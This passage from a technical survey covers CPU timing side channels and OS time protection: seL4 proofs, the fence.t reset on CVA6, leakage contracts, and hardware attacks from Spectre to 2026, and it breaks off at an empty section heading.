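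Even running domains one at a time can fail to isolate them if a device keeps using memory. Sethu (2025), in *A Usable System Model for Time Protection*, tested seL4's time protection on Cheshire, a RISC-V research chip. One domain could still signal to the next even though each had its own cache colors. The cause was the display controller, which constantly reads the screen's contents from memory. When the first domain made many memory requests, the controller's own requests piled up, and the backlog slowed the next domain's reads. An interconnect that seems stateless can therefore have queues attached to it that hold state. Sethu's only real fix was to turn the display controller off.

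Separate controllers and sub-channels are enough for a few domains, but a cloud server with a hundred small customers would run out of them. It would need finer separation, which current hardware does not provide.

### Execution units shared by two threads

SMT threads on the same core compete from one cycle to the next for its few multipliers and other arithmetic circuits. These circuits hold nothing to flush, and software can't reserve one for a single thread.

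Defenders therefore either turn SMT off or use core scheduling, which gives all of a core's threads to one domain at a time. Paccagnella and colleagues describe turning SMT off as increasingly common among cloud providers and ordinary users.

On a chip with eight cores and two threads per core, four customers with three busy threads each would fit on six cores if they could share cores. Under core scheduling each customer needs two cores, so all eight are in use and four of the 16 thread slots stay empty. Customers with one busy thread each would leave the largest share of their thread slots empty, and those with an even number would leave none. Core scheduling also protects only the domains that the scheduler knows about. A cloud provider can keep different customers' virtual machines off the same core, but two users inside one machine may still share a core unless that machine's operating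 system applies the same rule.

Separating SMT threads costs throughput but needs no new hardware, which makes it the easiest of these cases for the one-chip claim.

### Power and clock frequency

A circuit uses more power when more of its bits change, so the power a program draws depends slightly on its data. Modern processors raise their clock speed when they have power to spare and lower it when they reach a limit. Constant-time code takes the same number of cycles whatever its secrets are, but if the secrets affect power, they can also affect how long each cycle lasts.

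Hertzbleed, which Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues published in 2022, exploits this on Intel and AMD processors. They attacked servers that used SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The attacker sent messages chosen to make the server's calculation produce a long run of zeros or not, depending on the next bit of the secret key. Handling zeros takes less power, so the processor ran faster and the reply came sooner. The attack extracted the full key from Cloudflare's constant-time implementation in 36 hours and from Microsoft's in 89. Mathematicians broke SIKE within two months, but the processors still run faster when they use less power.

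A 2023 follow-up, *DVFS Frequently Leaks Secrets*, extended the attack to other cryptography. It also showed that the power used by a graphics processor on the same chip affects the main processor's clock speed, and used this effect in Chrome to read pixels from another website. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (2026), a review of how researchers benchmark side-channel attacks, cites covert channels built from power management, current management, and changes in the clock speed of the parts of a chip outside the cores.

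Suppose that two domains run on different cores of a chip with a 100-watt limit. When domain A is idle, B can draw 90 watts and run at 4 GHz. When A is busy, each gets 50 watts and B runs at 3 GHz. (The figures are illustrative.) A job of 12 billion cycles then takes B either 3 or 4 seconds, so B can infer from the time whether A was busy. Dividing the power budget into fixed 50-watt shares would prevent this, because the job would always take 4 seconds, but it would then take a third longer than necessary whenever A is idle.

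Partitioning power would take more than a limit for each domain. Each domain's cores would also need their own clock, controlled only by that domain's power use, and the shared cache and interconnect would need a separate, fixed power allowance. When domains take turns on a core, the power controller would have to clear its record of the previous domain's consumption, because it averages power over a period that may include the earlier turn. Heat is harder to isolate, since software can't reset the temperature of silicon and cores warm their neighbors. A manufacturer could avoid this problem by setting the power limits so low that the chip never gets hot enough to slow down, however busy the cores are.

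Dividing the budget would not stop Hertzbleed, because the victim's own data affects its speed and the attacker only has to time the reply. The defender would also have to pad the reply times or hold the clock speed constant. On most systems, turning off frequency boosting, the feature that runs cores above their guaranteed speed, holds the clock speed constant. The Hertzbleed researchers describe the resulting slowdown as extreme, and they warn that a machine with lowered power limits may still change speed. Most chips therefore have a fix now, but one that slows them less would need controls that manufacturers don't currently provide.

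### Memory that domains share on purpose

The other cases involve domains that should not interact, but useful systems also contain domains that need to communicate. Time-protected seL4 had no safe way to support this, because domains that share memory also share part of the cache. Sethu aimed to let a writing domain send data to a reading domain without leaking anything else. The reader should not be able to tell which parts of the buffer the writer had read, and the writer should learn nothing about the reader. No defense can stop the writer from hiding a message in the data itself, because the policy allows it to send any data.

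In Sethu's working design, each domain has its own copy of the buffer in its own cache colors. When the writer's turn ends, either the kernel or a trusted program copies the data across. The copy takes longer if the writer has pushed the buffer out of the cache, so it has to be padded. Sethu allowed 55,000 cycles per 4-kilobyte page for the kernel's copy and 30,000 for the trusted program's. Across the tests, the leak was never larger than noise could produce.

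Two things weaken this result. The padding times were the longest times measured over 20,000 copies, so a slower copy is possible. Sethu also had to suppress an unexplained leak in seL4's scheduler with a temporary workaround before running some of the tests.

Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, a talk at the seL4 Summit in September, put the overhead of copying at about 19 to 34 percent per page. These are percentages of the time taken by a switch between domains, which was about 162,000 cycles with nothing to copy, rather than of a program's running time. Sethu measured the increase for different buffer sizes:

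| Pages in the buffer | Kernel makes the copy | Trusted program makes the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 2 | 68% | 44% |
| 10 | 340% | 195% |
| 20 | 680% | 383% |

The effect on a program depends on how often domains switch. If each turn lasts 100 times as long as a switch with nothing to copy, a one-page kernel copy adds about a third of a percent to the total time, and a 20-page copy adds nearly 7 percent. Copying also fills the reader's part of the cache with the new data, which slows the reader's later work, but Sethu didn't measure by how much.

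A lower-overhead approach would be to let both domains use one buffer and put the cache in the same state at every switch. Cheshire cannot flush only the buffer from its last-level cache when that cache is divided by color. The kernel could instead read the entire buffer into the cache, which is meant to leave every line present regardless of what the writer did. Ge and colleagues used this method for the small amount of data shared between copies of the seL4 kernel. Buckley and colleagues argued in 2023 that it could not fully close the channel, and Sethu's experiments confirm this for shared buffers, even when the buffer has its own cache color.

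Cheshire's last-level cache evicts lines at random, and each of its sets holds eight lines. Suppose nine lines of the buffer belong in one set. The reader will time one of them, and the writer may touch the other eight. If the writer touches none and the set is empty, the kernel's first eight reads fill it, starting with the reader's line. The ninth read then has a 1/8 chance of evicting the reader's line.

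If the writer touches all eight of its lines, the set is full, so when the kernel loads the reader's line, it evicts one of the writer's. The kernel then has to reload that line, which evicts another, and so on. If evictions are uniformly random, each reload has a 1/8 chance of evicting the reader's line, and the overall chance is ((9/8)⁸ − 1)/8, or about 20 percent. The reader is therefore more likely to find its line missing if the writer was active.

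Sethu measured this leak and found that it was strongest the first time a writer used it and faded with repeated use. A larger buffer, with unused pages that lengthened the chain of evictions, leaked 0.118 bits on first use, compared with 0.002 from noise. Sison adds that nobody could prove the method safe without knowing how the cache chooses which line to evict. Reserving colors for shared memory is also wasteful, since typical Arm boards have only 16 colors.

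Cheshire also has hardware that can divide its last-level cache into partitions of adjustable size and flush one without disturbing the others. Sison reports that the seL4 researchers are building shared memory on this feature and are still adding the padding the flush needs. On x86 and Arm, programs can already flush chosen addresses from the cache, so a similar design there may not need new hardware. Until one of these designs works, domains can share data safely only by copying it, which adds overhead.

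## How to show that no shared state was missed

An operating system can divide or reset every shared resource only if somebody knows what they all are, and chips contain parts that no manual mentions. On Haswell, Ge and colleagues found a leak through a prefetcher only because they were testing the L2 cache. A defender can build a reset that doesn't depend on a list of parts, or prove from the chip's design and the operating system's code that no signal gets through.

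### Erasing everything by default

Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues at ETH Zürich and UNSW Sydney designed such a reset, a single instruction called fence.t that an operating system runs when it hands a core from one domain to another. Their 2022 paper, *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, describes adding it to CVA6, a 64-bit RISC-V core whose source code is public. CVA6 is simple by modern standards and starts instructions in program order, but it has caches, a TLB and branch predictors. Without a defense, it leaked up to 4 bits per turn.

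They built three versions of fence.t. The Basic Flush clears the L1 caches, the TLBs and the branch predictors, which attackers usually target. It still leaked, so they searched the design by hand for other parts that might affect timing. They found the circuits that generate pseudo-random numbers to decide which cache line to evict, the records that the TLBs use to decide which entry to evict, and several arbiters, which decide which memory request goes next. The Full Flush clears these too.

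Microreset reverses the procedure. Each bit of state in a core's logic sits in a small circuit called a flip-flop, and the group gave every flip-flop in the design an input that clears it. They then exempted only what the ISA requires the core to remember, which is the registers and the program's current position, along with the controller that runs the reset. The instruction works in six steps:

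1. Save the address of the next instruction.
2. Write modified cache lines back to memory.
3. Wait for outstanding memory requests to finish.
4. Overwrite the memory arrays inside the caches, which have no clear input.
5. Clear all the other flip-flops.
6. Resume the program from the saved address.

The main advantage of listing what to keep, as Microreset does, is that ordinary testing will probably expose an omission, because the core loses data that a program needs. If a designer instead leaves a part off a list of things to clear, the result is a leak, but every program still runs correctly.

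The group compared the three versions by having a sender and a receiver take turns on the core under an experimental version of seL4. They had already divided the L2 cache by color, so any remaining leak should have come from the core itself. Each test used a million samples. The table shows the leak in thousandths of a bit per turn for the version of CVA6 whose data cache passes every write on to the next level. The figure in parentheses is the most that noise alone would likely produce.

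| Resource | No defense | Basic Flush | Full Flush | Microreset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 1,629 (0.5) | 10.7 (1.6) | 248.4 (10.0) | 21.9 (27.8) |
| L1 instruction cache | 1,891 (0.5) | 9.5 (1.4) | 33.4 (42.0) | 42.0 (42.5) |
| Data TLB | 378 (0.1) | 1.7 (4.4) | 4.8 (5.7) | 4.3 (7.9) |
| Branch target buffer | 3,611 (0.1) | 54.8 (134.4) | 84.2 (156.5) | 137.6 (161.7) |
| Branch history table | 3,933 (0.4) | 137.4 (160.5) | 161.0 (160.0) | 0 (0) |

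The Full Flush cleared more than the Basic Flush but leaked far more through the data cache. The leak appeared only in some runs, depending on the hardware's initial state. Wistoff and colleagues simulated the core's circuits and found two causes. First, the flush signal lasted one cycle and reached different parts of the core at different times, so a part that still held old state could pass it to one that was already clean. Second, a memory request that arrived just before the flush could wait until the flush finished and then leave a trace on the clean state. Microreset waits for outstanding requests to finish and holds the clear signal for 16 cycles.

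A complete list of parts would not have been enough, because the timing of the reset also mattered. The test programs weren't designed to exploit these small leaks, and Wistoff and colleagues expect that an attack that was would transmit much more information.

With Microreset, every result in the table is within the noise limit. On the other version of CVA6, whose data cache holds modified lines, one result was slightly over, at 13.5 against a limit of 13.4. That is weak evidence of a leak, because if each of the ten tests has a 5 percent chance of exceeding its limit through noise, at least one will do so about 40 percent of the time. The high limits are more of a concern. For the branch target buffer, the test could not have distinguished a real channel of 0.16 bits per turn from noise. At 500 turns per second, such a channel would leak 80 bits per second.

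The reset also has to take a fixed time. On the version that holds modified lines, a sender that varied how many lines it modified could send 1.3 bits per turn without fence.t and 7.3 bits with it, out of a maximum of 8 for that test. The group therefore added a register that sets how many cycles after the timer interrupt fence.t should finish. The slowest switch they measured took 21,755 cycles, so they set the register to 22,000. The leak fell to 0.0014 bits, below the noise limit of 0.0016.

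Almost all of the added time comes from this wait. A protected switch took about 22,450 cycles with Microreset and 22,402 with either of the other versions. The times are close because the core clears most of its parts at the same time and spends most of the switch writing back lines. For a 1 GHz core that switches domains 1,000 times per second, this adds about 2.1 percent, or 0.3 percent if the cache never holds modified lines. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in the journal version of the paper, put the overall slowdown below 1 percent and the extra chip area at 0.13 percent. The earlier version also gives an area of 0.4 percent. Software that tried to clear the data cache by filling it with other data took about 41,000 cycles and removed at most about half of the leak, because the cache chooses which lines to evict pseudo-randomly.

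CVA6 is much simpler than the cores in phones and servers. An out-of-order core typically keeps the registers that the ISA defines in the same pool as results it may later discard, so designers must work out which entries to keep at each reset. Wistoff and colleagues expected this to take reasonable effort. The ETH Zürich group has since adapted the idea to OpenC910, an open-source out-of-order core, with a version of fence.t that relies partly on software. Wistoff (2024), in a talk to seL4 developers, put the slowdown at 1.0 percent and described a chip for cars that includes CVA6 cores with fence.t. Karlsson (2024), in *Minimal Partitioning Kernel with Time Protection and Predictability*, tested the instruction with a much smaller kernel than seL4 and reported better security and more predictable timing.

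However, Microreset only resets state inside the core. Defenders still need a list of the shared caches, memory controllers and connections outside it, and Wistoff listed main memory and the interconnect as still under investigation. Defenders also have to trust that the manufacturer implemented the reset correctly.

### Contracts that state what a chip may leak

To prove that a chip doesn't leak, we first have to specify what it is allowed to reveal, because a chip that revealed nothing about any program would have to run every program in the same time. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to write this down in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*. A leakage contract, the best-developed kind of hardware-software contract, lists what an observer may learn when a given program runs from a given starting state. It refers only to things the ISA defines, such as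 addresses and branches, so programmers can use it without knowing how the chip works.

Let *C*(*p*, σ) be the list that the contract gives for program *p* starting from state σ, and let *H*(*p*, σ) be what an attacker can observe on the real hardware. The chip satisfies the contract if, for every program and every pair of starting states,

*C*(*p*, σ) = *C*(*p*, σ′) implies *H*(*p*, σ) = *H*(*p*, σ′).

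In other words, if the contract doesn't distinguish two secrets, the attacker can't either.

A common contract allows hardware to leak only the direction of each branch and the address of each read and write. Suppose a program writes the number 5 to a location that holds a secret. The address is the same whether the secret is 5 or 7, so the hardware must behave identically in both cases. A chip with silent stores would break the contract by skipping the write if the secret were 5. A tool that compares the two runs would find the difference even if it weren't designed to look for silent stores.

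Contracts can also divide responsibility for Spectre between the chip's manufacturer and the programmer. One contract might allow the processor to leak only the addresses that a program uses on its correct path. Another might also allow it to leak the addresses it uses after a wrong guess. The second is easier for a manufacturer to satisfy, but programmers must then ensure that no secret affects an address, even on a path the processor follows only because of a wrong guess. Guarnieri and colleagues worked out which contracts several proposed Spectre defenses satisfy, using a simplified mathematical model of an out-of-order processor.

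The contract does not require a list of channels, but it depends on *H*. If *H* includes cache contents and each instruction's finish time, a proof covers leaks through anything that affects either. The proof does not cover an attacker who can also observe traffic on the interconnect.

### Checking the source code of hardware

Engineers write chip designs in languages that specify what every register contains and how it changes on each clock cycle. A model checker is a program that analyzes all possible behaviors of such a design rather than a sample. To look for leaks, researchers usually give the checker two copies of the core that run the same program with different secrets, and ask whether anything an attacker could observe ever differs between them. The checker either returns a cycle-by-cycle example of a difference or shows that none exists, unless it runs out of time or memory first.

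The difficulty is the size of the design. A 32-kilobyte cache holds 262,144 bits, and the checker has to reason about two copies of the cache and of the rest of the core. Researchers reduce the work by leaving out or simplifying the contents of large arrays, and by proving that if the two copies agree on certain registers in one cycle, they will also agree on them in the next. Finding the right set of registers can take much of the effort. Finding a leak in a large design is also easier than proving that there is none, because the checker can stop at the first leak it finds.

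*Microarchitectures as Root-of-Trust in Computing Systems* (Kunz and Stoffel, 2024) argues that designers need this kind of analysis because software alone cannot patch some hardware vulnerabilities. Kunz and Stoffel's group developed Unique Program Execution Checking (UPEC), which checks whether protected data can affect the parts of a core that an attacker can observe. UPEC does not rely on descriptions of known attacks, and it uncovered two new attack scenarios. The other main tools check leakage contracts or look for state that one program leaves behind for the next.

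| Tool | Published | What it checks | Designs it has handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPEC | From 2019 | Leaks of protected data through transient execution | The in-order Rocket core, CVA6 and the out-of-order BOOM |
| LeaVe | 2023 | Whether a core satisfies a leakage contract | Three small in-order RISC-V cores |
| AutoCC | 2023 | Whether one program's leftover state can change how a later program runs | Two RISC-V cores, including CVA6, and two accelerators |
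| Contract Shadow Logic | 2025 | Whether a core that speculates satisfies a leakage contract | Several cores, three of them out-of-order |
| LeaSyn | 2025 | Which contract a core satisfies, with a proof | Six open-source RISC-V cores |

LeaSyn is useful for older designs whose makers never wrote a contract. It starts from a list of possible leaks, uses tests to select the ones the core has, and then tries to prove that there are no others. If a core's multiplier takes longer for some numbers, the contract would have to list multiplication as an operation that reveals its inputs, and cryptographic programmers could then avoid multiplying secrets.

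AutoCC is closest to what time protection needs because it checks what remains after an operating system switches between programs. According to Wistoff, it found three counterexamples in CVA6, which are runs where one program could affect another, and the designers fixed them. A model checker can cover programs that nobody has thought to write, whereas the sender and receiver in the earlier measurements could reveal only the leaks they happened to trigger.

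All of these designs are open-source. BOOM, the most complex, is a research core from the University of California, Berkeley, and is considerably smaller than the main cores in current laptops and servers. The tools have mostly examined single cores, so their results don't cover a complete chip with many cores, a shared cache and several memory controllers.

### Proving time protection without knowing the time

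Even a perfect reset won't prevent leaks if the operating system fails to use it or leaks something itself. The seL4 kernel is a good candidate for a proof that neither happens, because its developers have already proved that programs can't pass information through memory and other state that the kernel tracks. For years they considered a similar proof about timing infeasible, because nobody outside the manufacturer can say exactly how long an instruction takes.

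*Towards Provable Timing-Channel Prevention* (Heiser, Murray and Klein, 2020) argues that the proof needs to assume only that the time an instruction takes is some fixed function of the hardware's state, so it doesn't need exact times. This reduces the timing question to who can change which state, and the existing seL4 proofs already deal with questions of that kind.

Their argument rests on three assumptions about the hardware: that it has mechanisms to divide or flush microarchitectural state, that these mechanisms work, and that together they cover all the state that affects timing. The original objection still applies to the third assumption. The proof doesn't answer that objection, but turns it into a precise requirement that hardware designers can test or prove separately.

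Sison, Buckley and colleagues, in *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, gave the first formal definition of time protection in 2023. They divide microarchitectural state into a part that the operating system flushes and a part that it partitions, and add a clock. What a domain can observe depends on whether it is running:

| | Flushed state | Partitioned state | Exact time |
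|---|---|---|---|
| Domain that is running | All of it | Its own part, and any part that collides with memory the kernel shares | Yes |
| Domain that is waiting | None | Its own part, apart from what collides with the kernel's shared memory | No |

The notation *s* ~ᵤ *t* means that two states of the whole machine, *s* and *t*, look the same to domain *u*. If *s* ~ᵤ *t*, the schedule is at the same point in both states, and anything the running domain is permitted to send to *u* is the same in both, then time protection requires the states to look the same to *u* after the next step. A running domain may leave traces of its secrets in the caches, but they must be gone before another domain can observe them.

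Realistic systems need the allowance for permitted messages. Sison and colleagues give the example of a web browser that may reach the network only through a trusted encryption server. The browser has to send data to the server but should not be able to bypass the encryption by signaling to the network software through the cache. A definition that banned all communication would rule out this system, and one that allowed a domain to learn everything about its correspondent would permit the leak.

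The definition requires the kernel, at each switch, to flush the part of the off-core cache that its shared memory uses, flush all on-core state, change to the next domain, and wait until a time fixed in advance. The schedule is also fixed, so a domain cannot signal by giving up its turn early. Sison and colleagues proved that a general model of an operating system that follows these rules satisfies the definition. They checked the proof with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each logical step. The proof did not yet cover seL4.

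### The connection to seL4's code

Another obstacle is that nobody can write down the exact order in which the kernel's instructions reach memory, because an out-of-order processor rearranges them and the compiler may too. Buckley and colleagues instead use a set of "touched addresses", which includes every address the kernel might use on a domain's behalf. If the kernel reads one entry of a 64-entry table, the set may contain the whole table. The proof then covers every possible sequence of reads and writes within the set, provided that the set stays inside the domain's own partition. Including extra addresses from that partition does no harm.

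Buckley and colleagues have proved, as their main theorem, that a kernel does not leak through the microarchitectural state in the model if it meets four conditions. It must already protect confidentiality in the ordinary sense, treat its record of touched addresses as part of what it must protect, keep all its accesses within the current domain's partition, and perform each switch correctly. Applying the theorem to seL4 requires proving that seL4 meets these conditions.

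The theorem also needs hardware that behaves as the model says:

| Assumption about the hardware | What would violate it |
|---|---|
| One operation returns all the flushed state to a fixed value | A predictor or queue that the operation misses |
| The time to reach an address in an off-core cache depends only on whether it and the addresses that compete with it are cached | A prefetcher that remembers another domain's activity, as Ge and colleagues suspected on Haswell |
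| The time for a flush has a known maximum | A rare slow case that nobody has measured |
| The operating system can wait until an exact time after the timer interrupt | An interrupt or a system call that overruns the allowance |
| Only one core is running, with one thread | A second core that competes for the interconnect |

Work on the proof has already led Buckley and colleagues to correct one error that tests had missed. They realized that loading the kernel's shared data into the cache at each switch could not fully close that channel. They also found that nearly all of the shared data could be divided between domains and that the kernel always reads the rest in the same order, so seL4 no longer needs the loading step.

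The part of the proof about seL4 itself is unfinished. The kernel's existing proofs run to more than a million lines, and many rely on showing that some piece of code changes nothing. Once the model records touched addresses, even a read changes the record. Buckley and colleagues tried to preserve the old proofs by restating "changes nothing" as "changes nothing except the record". In September 2026, Sison reported that even with this change, more than 685 proofs were still broken after the group's earlier repairs: about 245 about the kernel's basic properties, 94 about access control and 346 about information flow. Others would break at the C code level, because the C code uses addresses that don't appear in the abstract model.

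The group's model therefore now fixes the set of permitted addresses for each domain in advance, instead of updating a record at every access, and the proof shows that the kernel's references to its objects never point outside that set. A read then changes nothing, as before. In September the group was still proving this for the whole abstract model, but had otherwise connected that model to the 2023 theorem. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, worked on the next stage, showing that the C program stays within a partition if the more abstract program does.

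These setbacks mostly concern how to organize a very large proof, and none of them suggests that time protection is impossible. The work also stopped when its Australian funding ran out and restarted in 2025 with German government funding, according to the project page of UNSW's Trustworthy Systems group. The present effort covers only domains that may not communicate at all, so proofs for domains that exchange data will have to come later.

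### What nobody has proved about commercial chips

In Sison, in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, published in July 2026, the seL4 proof "relies entirely" on new hardware promises.

On the x86 and Arm chips that the UNSW group tested, the operating system could not flush many of the resources on the core, and none of the chips had hardware support for waiting until an exact time. Cheshire, which is built around CVA6, now supports both operations. The German company PlanV plans to verify the hardware that implements fence.t, and a RISC-V task group is considering whether to add the instruction to the standard. If PlanV and the seL4 group both succeed, they will have proofs for the reset on one open core and for the kernel that uses it.

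None of this work gives a comparable result for the processors that Intel, AMD and Apple sell. Their source code is secret, so outsiders can't run the checking tools on it. A manufacturer could run the tools privately and publish only a contract, but customers would have to trust it, and the tools would have to handle much larger cores than they have so far. A manufacturer could also build something like Microreset without publishing its design. That would make the promise simpler, but the manufacturer would still have to show that the reset covers every part of a complicated core, including any state that its microcode keeps. Until then, outsiders can only test finished chips, and those tests can miss leaks.

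The seL4 proof does not cover multicore chips. It assumes a single core, and the proof of the kernel's ordinary correctness on several cores is unfinished. Heiser and colleagues considered an Intel feature that limits each core's memory bandwidth, but the chip enforces the limit only approximately, so a sender could still signal through the variation. They left interconnect channels out of the proof and say this is acceptable if only one core runs while sensitive code is executing, all the cores belong to one domain, or deliberate leaks between cores are not a concern.

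These proofs also don't cover power consumption. A hardware design's source code specifies what each register holds on each cycle, but not how much power the circuit uses or how long a cycle lasts. A core could therefore satisfy a contract that counts time in cycles and still be vulnerable to Hertzbleed.

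## What the attacks found since 2018 show

Published attacks are the best outside evidence of how well Intel, AMD and Apple processors keep domains apart. Each attack that crosses a domain boundary also shows where the one-chip claim failed on a real chip.

The leaking hardware may have been an *unlisted resource*, meaning nobody had recognized that one domain could use it to learn about another. Defenders may have known about the resource but had *no separation* for it, because the chip had no mechanism for dividing or resetting it. Or the cause may have been a *faulty separation*, a mechanism meant to keep domains apart that was incomplete or wrongly built.

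If each generation of chips adds shared state that nobody notices, many attacks should involve unlisted resources. If chips have a limited set of shared resources, most of them already known, new attacks should keep exploiting the same few.

### From Spectre to a faulty barrier

Spectre and Meltdown, the two attacks disclosed in January 2018, had different causes. One Spectre variant plants false targets in the branch predictor, which programs share. Two years earlier, Ge and colleagues had measured leaks through branch predictors and found no command that cleared the predictors, so this variant exploited a lack of separation between programs. The later interconnect attacks and Hertzbleed did too.

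Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory because the processor passed the data to later instructions before acting on the result of its permission check. Foreshadow, published in August 2018, got past similar checks and read data that other virtual machines had left in the L1 cache.

In May 2019, several groups published microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), a set of leaks from the small buffers that hold data on its way into and out of a core. These buffers were unlisted resources, because defenders had not considered that another program could read them. The division circuit in AMD's first Zen chips was also an unlisted resource. It kept the result of an earlier division, and a program that divided by zero could briefly compute with that result.

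Some of the fixes took more than one attempt. Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, tested a range of them on Intel and AMD chips. Linux developers had almost adopted a patch for the division leak that cleared the circuit only after an error. Outside reviewers objected, and the tests confirmed that the patch would not have worked. Its replacement, a harmless division before each return to an ordinary program, did work. For Meltdown, the group tried three versions of the standard defense:

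| Change before returning to the program | Result |
|---|---|
| Mark the kernel's memory pages as invalid | Meltdown still worked |
| Remove the kernel's pages from the program's address map | Meltdown stopped, but MDS leaks appeared |
| Remove the pages and clear the internal buffers | The tests found no leak |

The choice of reset instruction mattered too. Intel's command for flushing the L1 data cache stopped both MDS and Foreshadow, but an older instruction that empties every cache stopped neither. A defender therefore has to know which parts of the processor an instruction resets, and cannot reliably infer this from its name or general purpose.

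Intel's defenses against the branch predictor attacks included a mode meant to keep ordinary programs from steering the kernel's predictions and a barrier command meant to discard one program's predictions before another runs, but both were faulty. In 2022, researchers steered the kernel's predictions despite the mode by manipulating the record of recent branches, which the mode did not isolate. *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (Wikner, 2024) describes a flaw in the barrier on two recent Intel core designs. A microcode bug let some predictions about where functions return survive the barrier, and Wikner used them to attack one process from another.

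### Attacks published in 2025

In May 2025, a group at ETH Zurich published Branch Privilege Injection, an attack on Intel processors. These processors update their branch predictor slightly after a branch has run. If a program enters the kernel before the update takes effect, the processor can label the program's prediction as the kernel's and may later follow it while running the kernel. On a 13th-generation Intel chip with the default protections on, the group read kernel memory at about 5.6 kilobytes per second, or a gigabyte in roughly two days. Intel released a microcode update. The attack is a case of faulty separation, because the protections worked as designed except during the short delay before an update took effect.

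VMScape followed in September. Graf, Rüegge and colleagues, also at ETH Zurich, found that a customer's virtual machine could influence predictions in the program that manages virtual machines on the host. Their paper's title, given in Briefly's *VMSCAPE Spectre vulnerability leaks cloud secrets*, describes the problem as "incomplete branch predictor isolation". The attack worked on AMD's Zen processors and Intel's Coffee Lake without any change to the host's software or settings. On a Zen 4 chip it leaked 32 bytes per second, enough to extract an encryption key. Linux developers fixed it with a patch that, according to Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape*, does not slow the system much. I count this as a faulty separation because the hardware could already clear the predictor, but the operating system didn't do so at the right moment.

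Oleksenko and colleagues found the Transient Scheduler Attacks, which AMD disclosed in July 2025, by running random programs in pairs of domains and looking for unexpected differences. On a Zen 4 chip, they saw two serious leaks. One let a virtual machine learn data that another had recently used. When the attacker reads from an address and the L1 cache holds the victim's data for the same virtual address, the victim's value affects how long the attacker's next few operations take, even though the two addresses map to different physical memory. The other leak let an ordinary program learn any bit of roughly the last 32 values written to memory, including values the kernel had written.

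The attacker gets one bit at a time but can repeat the process to read a whole range of memory. When the group wrote the paper, it did not know why the chip behaved this way. I count both leaks as unlisted resources because existing defenses weren't aimed at them and nobody outside AMD could have listed them. AMD provided fixes for both. The group reported neither leak on an older Zen 2 chip, so a later design may have introduced them.

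The same tests showed that AMD chips briefly run two privileged instructions even when an ordinary program issues them, contrary to what AMD had said. In both cases the separation was faulty because the permission check came too late. The values revealed are not sensitive, and AMD decided not to fix the flaws.

x86 processors carry out their more complicated instructions using microcode, which contains branches. *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* (Mosier, Nemati and colleagues, 2025) showed that Intel's processors predict the outcomes of these branches. Every Intel design tested always predicts that a conditional branch will not be taken. If the branch guards a permission check, a wrong prediction may let the processor continue past the check for long enough to leak data. The paper found that, on some Intel chips, these mispredictions were the cause of several known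 attacks that researchers had attributed to Spectre or Meltdown.

On Goldmont, a low-power Intel core, the group also read an internal buffer that no software can access at any privilege level. Goldmont is the only Intel design whose microcode researchers have published, so nobody outside the company can check the others in the same way. The group reported its findings to Intel in June 2024 and again in January 2025. Intel told its industry partners but had released no microcode update when the paper came out. I count this as an unlisted resource, though the skipped check could also count as a faulty separation. The predictor is fixed and does not depend on earlier programs, so wiping it between domains would have no effect. Mosier and colleagues instead propose changing the microcode so that sensitive values become zero whenever the processor mispredicts.

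The last of the five, *SMaCk* (Son, Moghimi and Gulmezoglu, 2025), exploited an old leak but got a much stronger signal from it. An x86 program can modify its own instructions, and the processor has to detect the change because it may already have fetched the old version. If the modified line is in the L1 instruction cache, the processor throws away the work in progress, which takes hundreds of cycles. *SMaCk* used that delay to find out which lines are in the cache.

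The two threads of a core share the L1 instruction cache, so a program on one thread can monitor code running on the other. With an older tool, a line in this cache was only 1 or 2 cycles faster to reach than one in L2, a difference that is very hard to detect through noise. On an Intel server chip, the most effective new method produced a gap of about 350 cycles between a line in the instruction cache and one in the last-level cache, compared with about 60 for the older tool. The researchers recovered a 2,048-bit RSA key from a vulnerable cryptographic library and, with a single observation, secret bits from a password protocol in OpenSSL. They propose detecting the attack with the processor's built-in event counters.

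Researchers had known for years that the instruction cache leaks, and software cannot divide it between two running threads, so this is a case of no separation. Core scheduling or turning off SMT would stop both the old and new methods, because each needs two domains on one core at the same time. The one-chip claim predicts this for a new attack on an old resource.

### Attacks published in 2026

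Three of the year's attacks appeared in August, including a Spectre attack on commercial RISC-V chips. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026) reports that many people had thought these chips too simple to be vulnerable, so the Linux kernel had no defenses for them. RISC-V has no dedicated instruction for stopping speculation, so the researchers tested ordinary instructions to find which ones stop it on existing processors. They also searched the kernel for vulnerable code, and Linux developers accepted several of their patches. According to SC Media, SiFive and T-Head are also working on the problem. Researchers have known since 2018 that branch predictors leak, so the attack exploits a known kind of leak on chips that lacked defenses against it.

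#### TONTOU

MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* describes how MIT researchers Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan attacked the brief delay between wiping a predictor and using it. If an interrupt arrives during that delay, the code that handles it can refill the predictor. On AMD chips, the software defense wipes the predictor immediately before each use, leaving a gap of two instructions, but the researchers still landed interrupts in that gap. They read kernel memory at about 5 bytes per second, and in half of their attempts they found and copied the file that holds the system's password hash. *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, 2026) reports that this took 18 minutes.

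The researchers also caused wrong predictions on Intel chips, despite a software defense on older models and a hardware defense on newer ones. The hardware defense worked on one Intel generation and failed on another, though both nominally have the same protection. AMD released a patch, and Bada reports that Intel instead paid the researchers a bounty. A second cleaning after each interrupt looks workable on AMD. On Intel it might make the attack more reliable, because the attack only requires that the interrupt always leave the predictor in the same state, whatever that is.

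This is a faulty separation, and it resembles the leak in the Full Flush version of fence.t, which also came from activity during the reset. The protected seL4 kernel avoids the problem by blocking the old domain's interrupts first. Doing the same in Linux at every use of the predictor would probably slow the system too much, according to MIT News. This is partly because Linux relies on a clean predictor each time one of its functions returns, whereas a kernel like seL4 flushes only when it switches domains, perhaps a hundred times per second.

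#### LoongLeak

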